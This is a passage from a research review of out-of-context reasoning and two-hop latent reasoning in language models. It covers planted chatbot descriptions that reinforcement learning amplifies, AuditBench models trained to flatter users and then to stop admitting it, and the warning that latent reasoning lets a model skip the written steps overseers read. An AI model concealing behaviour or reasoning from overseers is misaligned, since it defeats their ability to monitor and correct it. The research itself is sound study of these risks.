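### Recalling a description and acting on it

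Berglund and colleagues tested whether the models had learned the descriptions by asking them to recall each chatbot's task, using 50 prompts that did not appear in training. With enough data, even the smallest GPT-3 model did this about as well as possible, so its low score on the chatbot tasks was not due to a failure to learn the descriptions. For example, a model could state that Pangolin speaks German and still use English when answering as Pangolin.

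Cook and colleagues use two training losses that help explain the gap. Let c be a cue, such as a chatbot's name, and let s be the description that goes with it. Fine-tuning on the description lowers

−log p(s | c),

which measures how badly the model predicts the description's text. To act as the chatbot, the model also needs a low value of

−log p(y | c, x),

where x is a user's question and y is the right reply. No reply appears in the training data, so fine-tuning on descriptions does not lower this loss directly. It can improve only as a side effect, because both predictions depend on the same weights. Sample replies from other chatbots strengthen that side effect by rewarding the model for using a description when it writes a reply. Recall and action can therefore come apart, and a test of one may reveal little about the other.

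### Reaching the chatbot through its maker

In the version where the prompt did not name the chatbot, each chatbot had two aliases. Pangolin, for example, was both Latent's assistant and the assistant with a 64k context window. The researchers added 200 paraphrased documents linking each chatbot's name to its aliases, and no document mentioned both an alias and a behaviour. The best model, LLaMA 13B, averaged only 9%.

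German was the exception to the generally poor results. With one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered most questions to Latent's assistant in German, although they had scored zero with another wording that named Pangolin directly. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain these replies, since nothing in the prompt points to German. However, if wording can affect scores more than the extra step of linking Latent to Pangolin, these scores are a poor measure of how hard that step is. Later researchers have built more controlled tests of whether models can join two facts.

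### When training rewards the described behaviour

A behaviour that a model rarely shows can become common if later training rewards it. Berglund and colleagues demonstrated this with LLaMA 7B and reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The prompts asked, in English, how Pangolin would respond to a request for a film review. The reward for a reply y was

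R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · german(y),

where sentiment(y) ranges from 0 for a negative review to 1 for a positive one, and german(y) is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise.

Before this stage, the researchers had fine-tuned some copies of the model on descriptions of all the chatbots and others on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin. The copies trained without the Pangolin descriptions learned to write glowing reviews, but their reward levelled off at about 0.95 and they never found the reward for German. The copies trained with those descriptions answered in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and their reward reached 9.16. The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 combinations of random seeds in each condition.

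Reinforcement learning can strengthen only replies that the model sometimes gives. A model that never answers an English request in German never receives the reward for German. The descriptions probably made German replies just common enough for training to reinforce them. In the earlier test, LLaMA 7B had answered as Pangolin in German 9% of the time, which would be more than enough.

This was a toy case, because the researchers designed the reward to match a description they had planted, and the prompt named the relevant chatbot. Still, the experiment shows that a low score on the chatbot tasks does not make a description harmless. The model also replied in German to prompts that named other chatbots, though much less often.

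### Which source a model believes

Some descriptions in real training data are mistaken or dishonest. Berglund and colleagues therefore attributed descriptions of 60 chatbots to two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions with no source, which agreed with TechNews in a set proportion of cases. They then asked GPT-3 what the other 20 chatbots do.

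The model gave TechNews's version in 98% of answers when TechNews had always been right, and in 92% when it had been right three times out of four. When the two sources were equally reliable, the figure was 60%, close to an even split. But the model only had to recall the right task. When the researchers also required it to perform the task, early results were inconclusive.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that the apparent reliability of new text can affect how a model learns from it. They tagged each definition of an alias with one of two random strings. In the first stage of fine-tuning, definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers about the alias, and definitions with the other never did. In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases with the same tags but no questions about them. Afterwards, it answered questions about a new alias better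 when the definition had carried the reliable tag.

Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and it learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. But the first stage had changed what it learned from each kind. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learns how to learn without a training method designed for that purpose. The effect was small. It first became noticeable in a model with a billion parameters and grew with model size.

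When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time in the first stage, the model accepted even false definitions with that tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. But when the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind a new alias, definitions with a third, unfamiliar tag worked better than those with the reliable tag. This does not fit the idea that the model simply trusts the better source, and the researchers could not explain it.

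They did find a possible mechanism. A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. If a definition has gradient g_D and a related question has gradient g_Q, a small training step of size η on the definition changes the error on the question by about

−η g_D · g_Q.

The more closely the two gradients point in the same direction, the more training on the definition helps with the question. After the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new definitions, the gradients were more closely aligned for definitions with the reliable tag. The model would therefore learn more from the same kind of training step when the source had been useful before. It is less clear why the gradients become aligned. Training on larger batches of examples weakened the effect, as one theory predicts, but it also made the model worse at everything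 else.

The researchers also considered whether the model stores each definition's tag and checks it when answering. They trained a simple classifier to read the tag from the model's activations while it processed a question about the alias. The classifier did no better than chance with the usual word order, so the model probably did not look up the tag at that point.

### Descriptions that conflict with examples

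A description can also conflict with examples of behaviour. *Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes weather reports for London in 2050. The model could copy the temperatures in past reports, or raise them because scientific papers in its training data predict warming.

Researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant gave advice about broken objects, such as chairs, but refused to give medical advice about body parts. The training data also included statements, in 200 different phrasings, that the assistant should answer questions about certain body parts that the conversations did not cover. It also included statements that the assistant should refuse questions about certain objects.

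The statements had a weak effect, shifting the log odds of advice versus refusal by an average of 0.58 in the direction they described. This multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a 1% chance of giving advice would become just under 2%. Meinke and Evans give 3%, which is too high for a shift of this size. The model still almost always followed the examples.

One test of model size used profiles of teachers. In one version, 80% of the teachers from European countries in the examples were men, while separate descriptions stated that nearly all teachers in a country missing from the examples, such as Italy, were women. The descriptions raised the log-odds that a teacher from the missing country was a woman by 0.31 in the smallest GPT-3, with 0.4 billion parameters, and by 0.52 in the 175-billion-parameter version. If the examples alone gave an Italian teacher a 20% chance of being a woman, a shift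 of 0.52 would raise it to about 30%, whereas a model that fully followed the description would give about 90%. The shifts were larger in Llama 2, at 1.46 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.99 for the 13-billion-parameter version, so the model family apparently mattered more than size.

Meinke and Evans tested whether the model had simply seen "Italy" and "female" close together and learned to repeat the association. They asked about a teacher from the capital city instead of the country, described only a country's cities and then asked about the country, and replaced "male" and "female" in the descriptions with words such as "men" and "women". The effects shrank but did not disappear, and most remained statistically significant. The models had therefore learned something from the meaning of the descriptions, though not enough to override the examples. Jose and Stastny (2026) found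 a similar limit in *Shallow Beliefs* when models are fine-tuned on synthetic documents about the models' own training. Such documents can steer a model through new associations but do not easily override existing ones.

### Inferring the chatbot from its replies

The chatbot prompts always contained a name or an alias that also appeared in the training data. Imran and colleagues removed this cue by reversing the inference. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots, Pangolin, Albatross and Axolotl. Albatross in this version gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The sample replies in the prompt looked like the model's own earlier answers, so the question that followed was about the model's name and behaviour.

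The researchers set two conditions for success. If x stands for replies typical of chatbot c, then a model that has inferred c from x should satisfy

p(c | x) > p(c′ | x) for every other chatbot c′, and p(c | x) > p(c).

The model must give the right name more often than the wrong ones, and more often than it did before it was given any replies. The second condition matters because fine-tuning can bias a model towards one name.

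GPT-4o favoured the name Pangolin even with no replies in the prompt, calling itself that 49% of the time. After one or more German replies, this rose to at least 84%, while the next most common chatbot name, Axolotl, stayed below 1%. The increase is good evidence that the model inferred its name from its behaviour, but it started from a high baseline.

The other cases failed. GPT-4o became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies full of vowels, and GPT-4o mini did not reliably name any of the three chatbots. The researchers suggest that "Axolotl" and "Albatross" may be harder to produce because they take more tokens, but concede that this would not explain why GPT-4o was also better at describing Pangolin's behaviour than the other two chatbots'.

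Imran and colleagues used only Axolotl in the version that moved the replies into training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a growing share of words beginning with vowels, from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. A model that had previously learned the descriptions took four rounds to average 50% vowel words in its own replies, while a model that hadn't took all seven. With GPT-4o mini, the descriptions made no significant difference.

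If the model learned faster because it had inferred that it was Axolotl, it should also identify itself as Axolotl when asked. The rate at which it did so rose until the second round, then fell below its starting point by the sixth, even as the behaviour grew stronger. The later rounds may have made the model forget the name. The descriptions could also have made vowel words easier to learn without any inference about identity.

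Imran and colleagues propose two explanations for their results. A model might infer the behaviour from the replies and then look up which chatbot behaves that way. Or fine-tuning might place a chatbot's name and behaviour so close together in the network that activating one also activates the other. Asking which chatbot would *not* have written these replies could help separate the explanations, because a simple association would wrongly favour the chatbot that behaves that way.

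### Later and larger models

Cook and colleagues gave newer models a harder version of the same problem. They trained the models on data that included the code of invented arithmetic functions, then asked for a function's output on a given input without showing its code in the prompt. This was harder because GPT-3 may already have known the calling code, while no model could have known what the invented functions do.

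The models learned little from code alone. They did much better when they had first learned how code relates to results, through an earlier stage of fine-tuning on 100 other functions with 30 worked examples each. After both stages, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B answered 37% of the test questions correctly, compared with zero before fine-tuning. The two stages play much the same role as the descriptions and sample replies of the extra chatbots.

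After this preparation, the model could learn as much from a single program as from up to 100 examples of its inputs and outputs, though this comparison doesn't count the preparation itself. The models could sometimes answer immediately, but they were more accurate when they wrote out the steps, and more accurate still with the code in the prompt. Larger models did better. All the models learned more from code than from a plain English description of the same function, but the difference was smaller for larger models.

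Cook and colleagues also tested models on invented grammars. After seeing only a grammar's rules in training, a model could write sentences without first writing out its reasoning, and these followed the rules far more often than random word sequences would. This task is more like the chatbot tests than arithmetic is, since the model has to produce text in a prescribed form.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used descriptions on a larger scale. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents about a fictitious model called PRISM-4. The documents reported invented evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed a particular behaviour, such as flattering users or growing steadily more excited during a conversation. They found this was enough to make the model show the behaviour when a prompt identified it as PRISM-4. They did this for 14 behaviours, many of them subtler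 than answering in German.

The published behaviour rates do not isolate the effect of the documents, because before measuring these rates the researchers trained the models to stop admitting to the behaviour, and that training included sample conversations that showed it. Even after this training, models that had learned from documents admitted to the behaviour more readily than models that had learned from sample conversations alone.

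## When a model can join two facts it learned separately

To name a typical dish of City 50337, GPT-3.5 had to combine the city's identity, which it had inferred during fine-tuning, with what it already knew about French cooking. Models often fail to combine facts in this way. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) studied this ability separately by stating every fact outright in the training data, so the models didn't have to infer any. They then asked the models two-hop questions, which link two facts through a bridge entity that the question doesn't name.

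### Two synthetic facts in separate documents

The researchers made up 693 sets of names, each with a person, the person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and Hay is the bridge entity. The training data presented each fact as a question and answer in 30 wordings, and the two facts of a set were always in separate documents.

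For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both immediately and with the spouse's name written out first. These examples gave the models practice in joining facts. For the other 243 sets, the training data contained only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. The test could therefore distinguish a model that had learned a general method for joining facts from one that had memorised the 450 answers.

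After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all recalled the single facts. They answered most of the held-out two-hop questions correctly when they could write out the steps, but scored no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

A model may learn to give the right city more probability without making it the top choice, and accuracy doesn't measure this partial learning. For the two open models, the researchers therefore compared the probabilities of the correct answers with those of the same answers shuffled among the questions. The two probabilities stayed nearly identical throughout training, so the models had not learned even a weak preference for the right city. The 2023 chatbot test that named only the maker also required two new links, which may be why the models did so badly on it.

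### Two repairs that failed

All these models are transformers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time and is thought to hold much of the network's factual knowledge. A token's vector passes through the layers once, in a fixed order. To answer the question about Russ, the network must first find Hay and then use Hay to find Showing. If it has stored the marriage only in layer 20 and the birthplace only in layer 10, it finds Hay after the vector has already passed the layer that stores the birthplace.

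Balesni and colleagues point out that this cannot be the whole explanation. If facts were stored in layers at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. They tested the idea anyway by controlling where Llama 3 stored each fact. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, and then all the layers on the two-hop questions. The model still could not join the facts. However, training in stages also made it worse at recalling single facts and at answering with written steps, so the result is not conclusive.

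Their other repair rewarded the network for finding the bridge entity. They added a term to the training loss,

L = L_LM + c · L_aux,

where L_LM is the usual error in predicting text, c is a small constant, and L_aux is high when the vector for "Russ's spouse" at layer 10 does not represent Hay. In one version, the vector counted as representing Hay if the logit lens could read that name from it. In the other, it had to resemble the vector that the network uses when "Hay" appears as an input token.

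L_aux fell to zero on the training questions but stayed near chance on the held-out ones. The network had apparently memorised which name to represent for each training question without learning to find spouses in general. The experiment therefore does not show whether the second step would have worked if the network had found the right spouse at layer 10.

### Conditions under which facts join

Llama 3 8B could answer some of the held-out questions immediately when both facts in each set appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues suggest that "Russ" then becomes useful for predicting "Showing" later in the document, so the model can learn a direct link between them and has less need to join the two facts. When they put sentences about the couple's heights and hobbies between the two facts, accuracy stayed about the same. Inserting facts about three other couples lowered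 accuracy, and inserting facts about ten reduced it to chance, although the model still gave the right answers a higher probability than shuffled ones.

Llama 3 without fine-tuning also answered some questions correctly when the prompt contained facts about 11 couples in random order. With both facts in the prompt, the model can use attention to access them and does not have to retrieve either from its weights.

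The most informative success was joining a synthetic fact to a real one. The researchers made 17 datasets of about 20 facts each, linking invented people to real things. One fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these facts alone, with no two-hop examples, and then asked questions such as who created her favourite language. To answer Martin Odersky, the model also needs the fact that he created Scala, which it could only have learned in pretraining. Because Nadia is invented, the model could not have memorised the combined answer.

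The model recalled more than 99% of the synthetic facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without written reasoning, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. If the two recalls were independent and joining them were free, the expected figure would be

0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 64%.

The assumption of independence matters little here, because the model almost always recalled the first fact and therefore recalled both about as often as it recalled the second. So when it could recall both facts separately, it still failed to join them about two times out of three. This estimate is rough, because the 20% includes some answers that were correct by chance and averages over 63 kinds of question with very different results.

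The food question about City 50337 has this same structure. GPT-3.5 learned during fine-tuning that the city was Paris, and it already knew that Paris is in France and that boeuf bourguignon is French. It could therefore answer the question, even though the newer GPT-4o could not join two synthetic facts. GPT-3.5's score is not comparable with the 20%, because it had only five dishes to choose from. If fine-tuning had also taught GPT-3.5 an invented speciality of Paris in a separate document, the model might well have failed to name it as the speciality of City 50337.

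Balesni and colleagues found their result surprising. If facts from fine-tuning were simply stored in a less usable form than facts from pretraining, a mixture of the two should also have failed. They did not explain the difference.

### Two lookups in one pass

A network could answer the question about Nadia's favourite language in four steps. Early layers combine the tokens of her name into a vector that represents her. Early or middle layers add the information that her language is Scala. Attention carries that information to the last token of the question, where later layers combine it with the request for a creator and produce the name Martin Odersky.

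Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, tested this account on OLMo-7b, an open model. To test new facts as the first link, they taught the model that John Doe lives in Tokyo and asked what language people in his city speak. To test them as the second link, they taught it that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. They measured how highly the model ranked the right answer among the possible ones, which is a more lenient test than requiring the model to produce it. The ranking improved for both kinds of question, but only at certain learning rates.

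The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that held the new fact. Let R be the log-probability of the right answer, and let C be one part of the network, such as a feed-forward block, whose weights fine-tuning changed from W_C to W′_C. The score

I_C = R[W_C ← W′_C] − R

measures how much the answer improves when C gets its new weights and everything else keeps its old ones. A high score means that C stores useful information about the new fact. Similar scores identified the parts that supply C with its input and the parts that turn its output into an answer.

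When the new fact was the first link, the model stored it mainly in the early and middle feed-forward blocks at John Doe's name, and later layers at the last token then mapped Tokyo to Japanese. When the new fact was the second link, the early and middle layers identified the city from the landmark, and the late feed-forward blocks at the last token held the mayor's name. Both patterns are consistent with the model doing the two lookups in sequence.

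Feng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning stored the same fact in both early and late layers. When they fine-tuned only the early layers, the model could use a new fact as the first link but not as the second. When they fine-tuned only the late layers, the reverse was true. A fact therefore has to be stored in the right layers for its role, though the failed repair on Llama 3 suggests that this is not enough.

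When a question chains more than two facts, the final answer can become readable inside the model before the bridge entities that lead to it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, gave GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B questions about real facts that required up to four steps. They copied vectors from inside the model into a second prompt, had the model continue the text, and checked which entities it named. In Llama 3's two-hop questions, the bridge entity first became readable at about layer 5 on average, and the answer at about layer 10. In its four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at the last token by about layer 4, and the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's tokens at about layer 6.

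A network that worked through the chain one fact at a time could not produce the answer before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, and that attention in later layers selects among them. Readings from early layers are noisy, but the answer still appeared before the first bridge entity when the researchers filtered out doubtful readings. This did not happen in two-hop questions, so the result does not contradict the account of two lookups. But that account may not extend to longer chains, at least for real facts, where pretraining may have linked the start of a chain directly to its end.

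### The second fact as the bottleneck

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from the bridge entity's different roles in the two facts. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to build a vector that makes "Hay" the next token. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it starts from "Hay" as a token in the text. A two-hop question requires the model to use the first lookup's output as the second lookup's input, but it has never had to look up Hay's birthplace from that kind of vector.

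Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, express the problem in terms of storage. Let f be a function that takes a person and a relation and returns another person. A program could find the best friend of Bob's boss by applying f twice:

f(f(Bob, boss), best friend).

A transformer cannot send a result back through layers that it has already passed. It may need two copies of the same facts, f₁ in earlier layers and f₂ in later ones:

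f₂(f₁(Bob, boss), best friend).

A model could memorise the answer to every two-hop question instead of joining facts. For N people and R relations, storing one reusable copy of the facts takes about N · R · log N bits. Storing two copies takes twice as much, and memorising every answer takes R times as much, or 17 times for the 17 relations in the data.

The researchers trained small transformers, with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, on invented profiles of up to 250,000 people. Earlier work had found that transformers can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The results for two-hop questions best fitted this limit if the networks had learned each fact twice. When the networks could write out the intermediate person, the results suggested that they had learned each fact only once.

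This evidence is indirect. In the researchers' test with single facts, capacity was closer to 1.6 bits per parameter. The classifiers they trained to read the bridge entity from the networks' activations also failed to find it. But the networks' answers to new questions also fitted the two-copy account. A network could use a fact as a second link only if it had seen that fact in the same role during training.

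Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same asymmetry and looked for its cause. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts made of arbitrary symbols. It saw every single fact, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop training questions. They then tested it on new two-hop questions of four kinds:

| First fact appeared in two-hop training | Second fact appeared in two-hop training | Accuracy on new questions |
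|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Eventually perfect |
| No | Yes | Improved later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

One possible cause was that the lower layers did not represent the bridge entity consistently. To test this, the researchers replaced the entity's vector in a two-hop question with one taken from a different fact about the same entity. As training continued, the model increasingly answered correctly despite the swap, even when the replacement came from a fact that had never been part of a two-hop question. The lower layers had therefore learned to represent the entity consistently enough for the rest of the model to use.

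The problem was in the upper layers. Suppose the model has learned Hay's birthplace only as a single fact. For the question "Where was Hay born?", the lower layers find Showing, and the upper layers only convert it into an output token. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive Hay and have to find Showing themselves, which they have never learned to do for this fact. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that a simple linear formula predicted the final vector from the layer-5 vector almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. When they trained the upper layers to look up the missing facts from internal vectors, accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially.

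The same researchers also sent vectors through one set of layers twice. This gives the network the reusable function f that an ordinary transformer lacks, and the network could then answer all four kinds of question.

Changing the training data can also help a model join separate facts. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) used a similar network and kept 5% of the facts out of all two-hop training questions. They presented every fact a second time, with a placeholder in front that moved it to the position of the second link. Accuracy on two-hop questions made from the excluded facts rose from near zero to perfect. The method failed when only the excluded facts had the extra format, and when the training data had no two-hop questions. The network had to learn from examples how to join facts, and the shared format apparently let it do the same with the excluded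 facts.

Venuto and Venuto also describe an experiment by Biran and colleagues on ordinary pretrained models. Copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one let the network retry the second lookup, which corrected up to 66% of the failed questions. This suggests that pretrained models often have both facts but obtain the bridge entity too late to use it.

### Exposure during pretraining

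These small networks worked with symbols, which made every fact easy to control but left out the variety of ordinary text. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in English, training GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled about 97% of the single facts but almost never joined two of them.

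The researchers then added pretraining text that combined facts about some of the people, and fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions. Accuracy reached 76% for people whose facts were combined in this text but whose questions were not used in fine-tuning. It stayed at chance for people whose facts never appeared in combination, whichever of the nine kinds of text was added. Text that always named the bridge entity did not help by itself, perhaps because the test questions left it out. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at chance even for people whose facts had been combined.

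Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to combined facts is necessary, and that the models learned associations specific to certain people rather than a general method. This seems to conflict with the result for Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, who never appeared in combined text either, but the two cases differ in the second fact. In the biographies, the friends and enemies of unexposed people were also unexposed, so neither fact had appeared in combination. Nadia's favourite language was Scala, and pretraining text probably contains many sentences that refer to Scala indirectly and then use a fact about it. Her case resembles the second row of the table above, in which only the first fact is new to two-hop use.

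The success with the mayor of Tokyo is harder to explain. OLMo's rankings improved even though the new fact was the second link and had not appeared in any two-hop question. The lenient measure may explain some of the difference, as may the copy of the fact that fine-tuning had placed in the late layers. Another possible reason is that the model already knew the bridge, Tokyo, well. Scala was familiar too, whereas Hay was unfamiliar in both facts about her. A familiar bridge cannot be enough on its own, since the entities in the symbolic experiments also appeared in many facts. A useful test would be to teach a model two new facts about a real city, such as who lives there and who its mayor is, and then ask for the mayor of that person's city.

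Feng and colleagues suggest how models might learn to use new facts during pretraining. When a model already knows a fact and then reads text that depends on it, training can strengthen the parts of the network that turn the fact into its implication. If the implication comes first, the model can only memorise it. To test this, they trained models further on both facts and implications. When all the facts came after all the implications, the models could not apply what they had learned to new facts.

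Some known facts also appear to be more usable than others. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support further inferences, from "inert" facts, which a model can recall but not build on in a given task. The best predictor of later generalisation was whether a simple linear method could read the facts from the model's activations before fine-tuning. The model's ability to recall the facts was a weaker predictor. The paper did not test two-hop questions, but a similar division could help explain why Llama 3 could recall 65% of the real facts and join only 20%.

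### Larger models and longer chains

Tests with real facts tend to give higher scores, partly because a model may not need both facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "the United States" because it associates her name with that country, or guess it because it is a common answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

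Liu and colleagues did not design their study to rule out such shortcuts. By their counts, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 59% of the two-hop questions for which it knew both facts, compared with about a third for the synthetic people. Shortcuts could account for part of the gap, although the questions were also different.

Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, made shortcuts unlikely by writing questions that join largely unrelated facts. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. A model has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Guessing the most common answer would be correct less than 5% of the time.

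Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions without written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and the older GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Scores also depended on which facts the questions used. On a set that Greenblatt expected to be better known, Opus 4 rose to 52% on two-hop questions, while Gemini 3 Pro fell to 53%.

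The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts that ended with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Filler contains no information about the question, but it gives the network more tokens at which to compute. It does not add layers, because an early layer at a later token cannot use the output of a late layer at an earlier token. The extra tokens may therefore help the network search for facts in parallel or make a weak result more reliable.

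Other results from Greenblatt indicate that a large part of the difficulty is having to do the steps in order. When asked to recall two numbers and add them, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 86%. When the models had to add two numbers and then name the element with that atomic number, the scores dropped to 36% and 7%. The network can look up both numbers at the same time, but it needs their sum before it can look up the element.

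The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because Google does not let users turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt supplied the beginning of the answer and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. The service might still have hidden some reasoning, and Greenblatt put the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at slightly under 10%. The Claude results do not have this problem, and they also show a clear improvement over GPT-4.

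Smaller models may barely be able to join two facts even when every fact is in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch, most of them on a trillion tokens of text. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then matched three more people to them with statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model had to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group.

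Random guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers clearly did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The same models were almost always right when the prompt stated the person's birth year directly, so the extra step caused the failure.

Greenblatt's results are compatible with Allen-Zhu's because Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude models are commercial systems with far more training, while Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pretraining. The closest comparison is a test in which Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which Meta had trained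 on roughly 15 times as much text as Allen-Zhu used, could also join some facts in its prompt, so size alone does not determine whether a model can do this.

Allen-Zhu recommends including reasoning examples early in pretraining, well before a model has read a trillion tokens. The experiments on exposure also support this. These results don't show that a large recent model could join two facts it learned only in fine-tuning, because Greenblatt's questions used facts from pretraining and Allen-Zhu's used facts in the prompt.

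### What written reasoning adds

A model that writes out the bridge entity doesn't need to do two lookups in one pass. Once it has written "Hay", the name enters the network at the first layer as input. The model can then look up Hay's birthplace as it would for a one-step question, and one stored copy of each fact is enough. With written reasoning, Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions, which included some with four steps.

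If a model could join facts only by writing out its reasoning, overseers could read the intermediate steps. Balesni and colleagues warn against relying on this, because the facts a model would need for harmful behaviour may already be in its prompt or closely associated in its weights. Tests that use unrelated trivia about invented couples may make joining facts look harder than it would be in those cases.

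A model also has to recall the right facts when it writes. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They first fine-tuned it on facts such as "dogs are a type of mammal" and "mammals are warm-blooded". They then gave it examples of written reasoning in which another model recalled relevant facts, worked through questions of its own and checked its answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct conclusions.

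On questions that required joining two of the trained facts, such as whether dogs are warm-blooded, the model scored almost as well as it did with the entire dataset in its prompt. Models trained by reinforcement learning without written reasoning scored lower. The skill also transferred to a second set of facts that the model had seen only in the initial fine-tuning. By contrast, adding ready-made conclusions to the training data did not help with facts for which the researchers had not generated conclusions.

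Written reasoning helped much less when the model had to reverse a fact and could not use another fact instead, such as when naming a fictional celebrity from a description. The model can propose a name, recall that person's description and check whether it matches the one given. Chaudhry and colleagues found that this raised accuracy well above chance, but the model often made mistakes when checking and was still far less accurate than a model given the facts in its prompt.

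## What fine-tuning changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues found that a small change to the network is often enough to produce out-of-context reasoning. In several tasks, the LoRA addition did little more than add a vector in one direction to the model's activations, and a vector of this kind could produce the reasoning by itself. This is a much smaller change than storing thousands of separate distances or building new mechanisms for working with code names, which are two ways GPT-3.5 might have learned that City 50337 was Paris.

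A fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour is called a steering vector. If h is the activation at some layer, steering replaces it with

h′ = h + v,

where v is the same whatever the text. Wang and colleagues studied the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, along with a task in which the latent fact is a trait of the model itself.

### A trait that the model infers about itself

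Betley, Bao and colleagues created the risk task in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on choices between a safe option and a risky one, and the training answers always favoured the same kind. The data never labelled an option as risky. The researchers then asked the models to describe their own attitude to risk, for example as a number from 0 to 100.

An early account of the Gemma experiments, *interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, gives one of the 288 training questions, in which meme A will definitely get 100 likes, meme B could get either 1,000 likes or none, and the model has to answer with a single letter. A copy of Gemma trained to pick the gambles later described itself as a risk-taker, and a copy trained to avoid them described itself as cautious. The researchers left out the usual chat formatting when they asked for these self-descriptions, because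 otherwise the model tended to reply that a language model has no personality.

### One layer is often enough

Wang and colleagues applied their rank-64 LoRA only to the feed-forward blocks. In one version they fine-tuned three matrices in every layer's block. In the other they fine-tuned only the last matrix in one layer's block, and repeated this for many layers to find the best layer.

| Task | Best single layer | How the two versions compared |
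|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe choices | 22 | About equally good when the single layer was between 20 and 30 |
| The function 3x + 2 | 2 | One early layer worked well, all layers together almost never |
| A city, Tokyo | 15 | One layer from 14 to 16 had some success, all layers together almost none |

The larger version's failure on cities and functions is odd, because it could have reached the same solution by leaving every other layer unchanged. Wang and colleagues think it probably overfitted. A model with more weights to adjust can more easily memorise individual distances or outputs, and so predict the training data without identifying the city. Limiting fine-tuning to one layer may have forced a more compact solution.

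Since OpenAI's fine-tuning method is undisclosed, GPT-3.5 may have learned City 50337 in some way that a single layer of Gemma cannot.

### From a LoRA addition to a single vector

To find out what the fine-tuned layer had learned, the researchers isolated the vector that LoRA added at each of 40 tokens per task. These were the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet in 1805.

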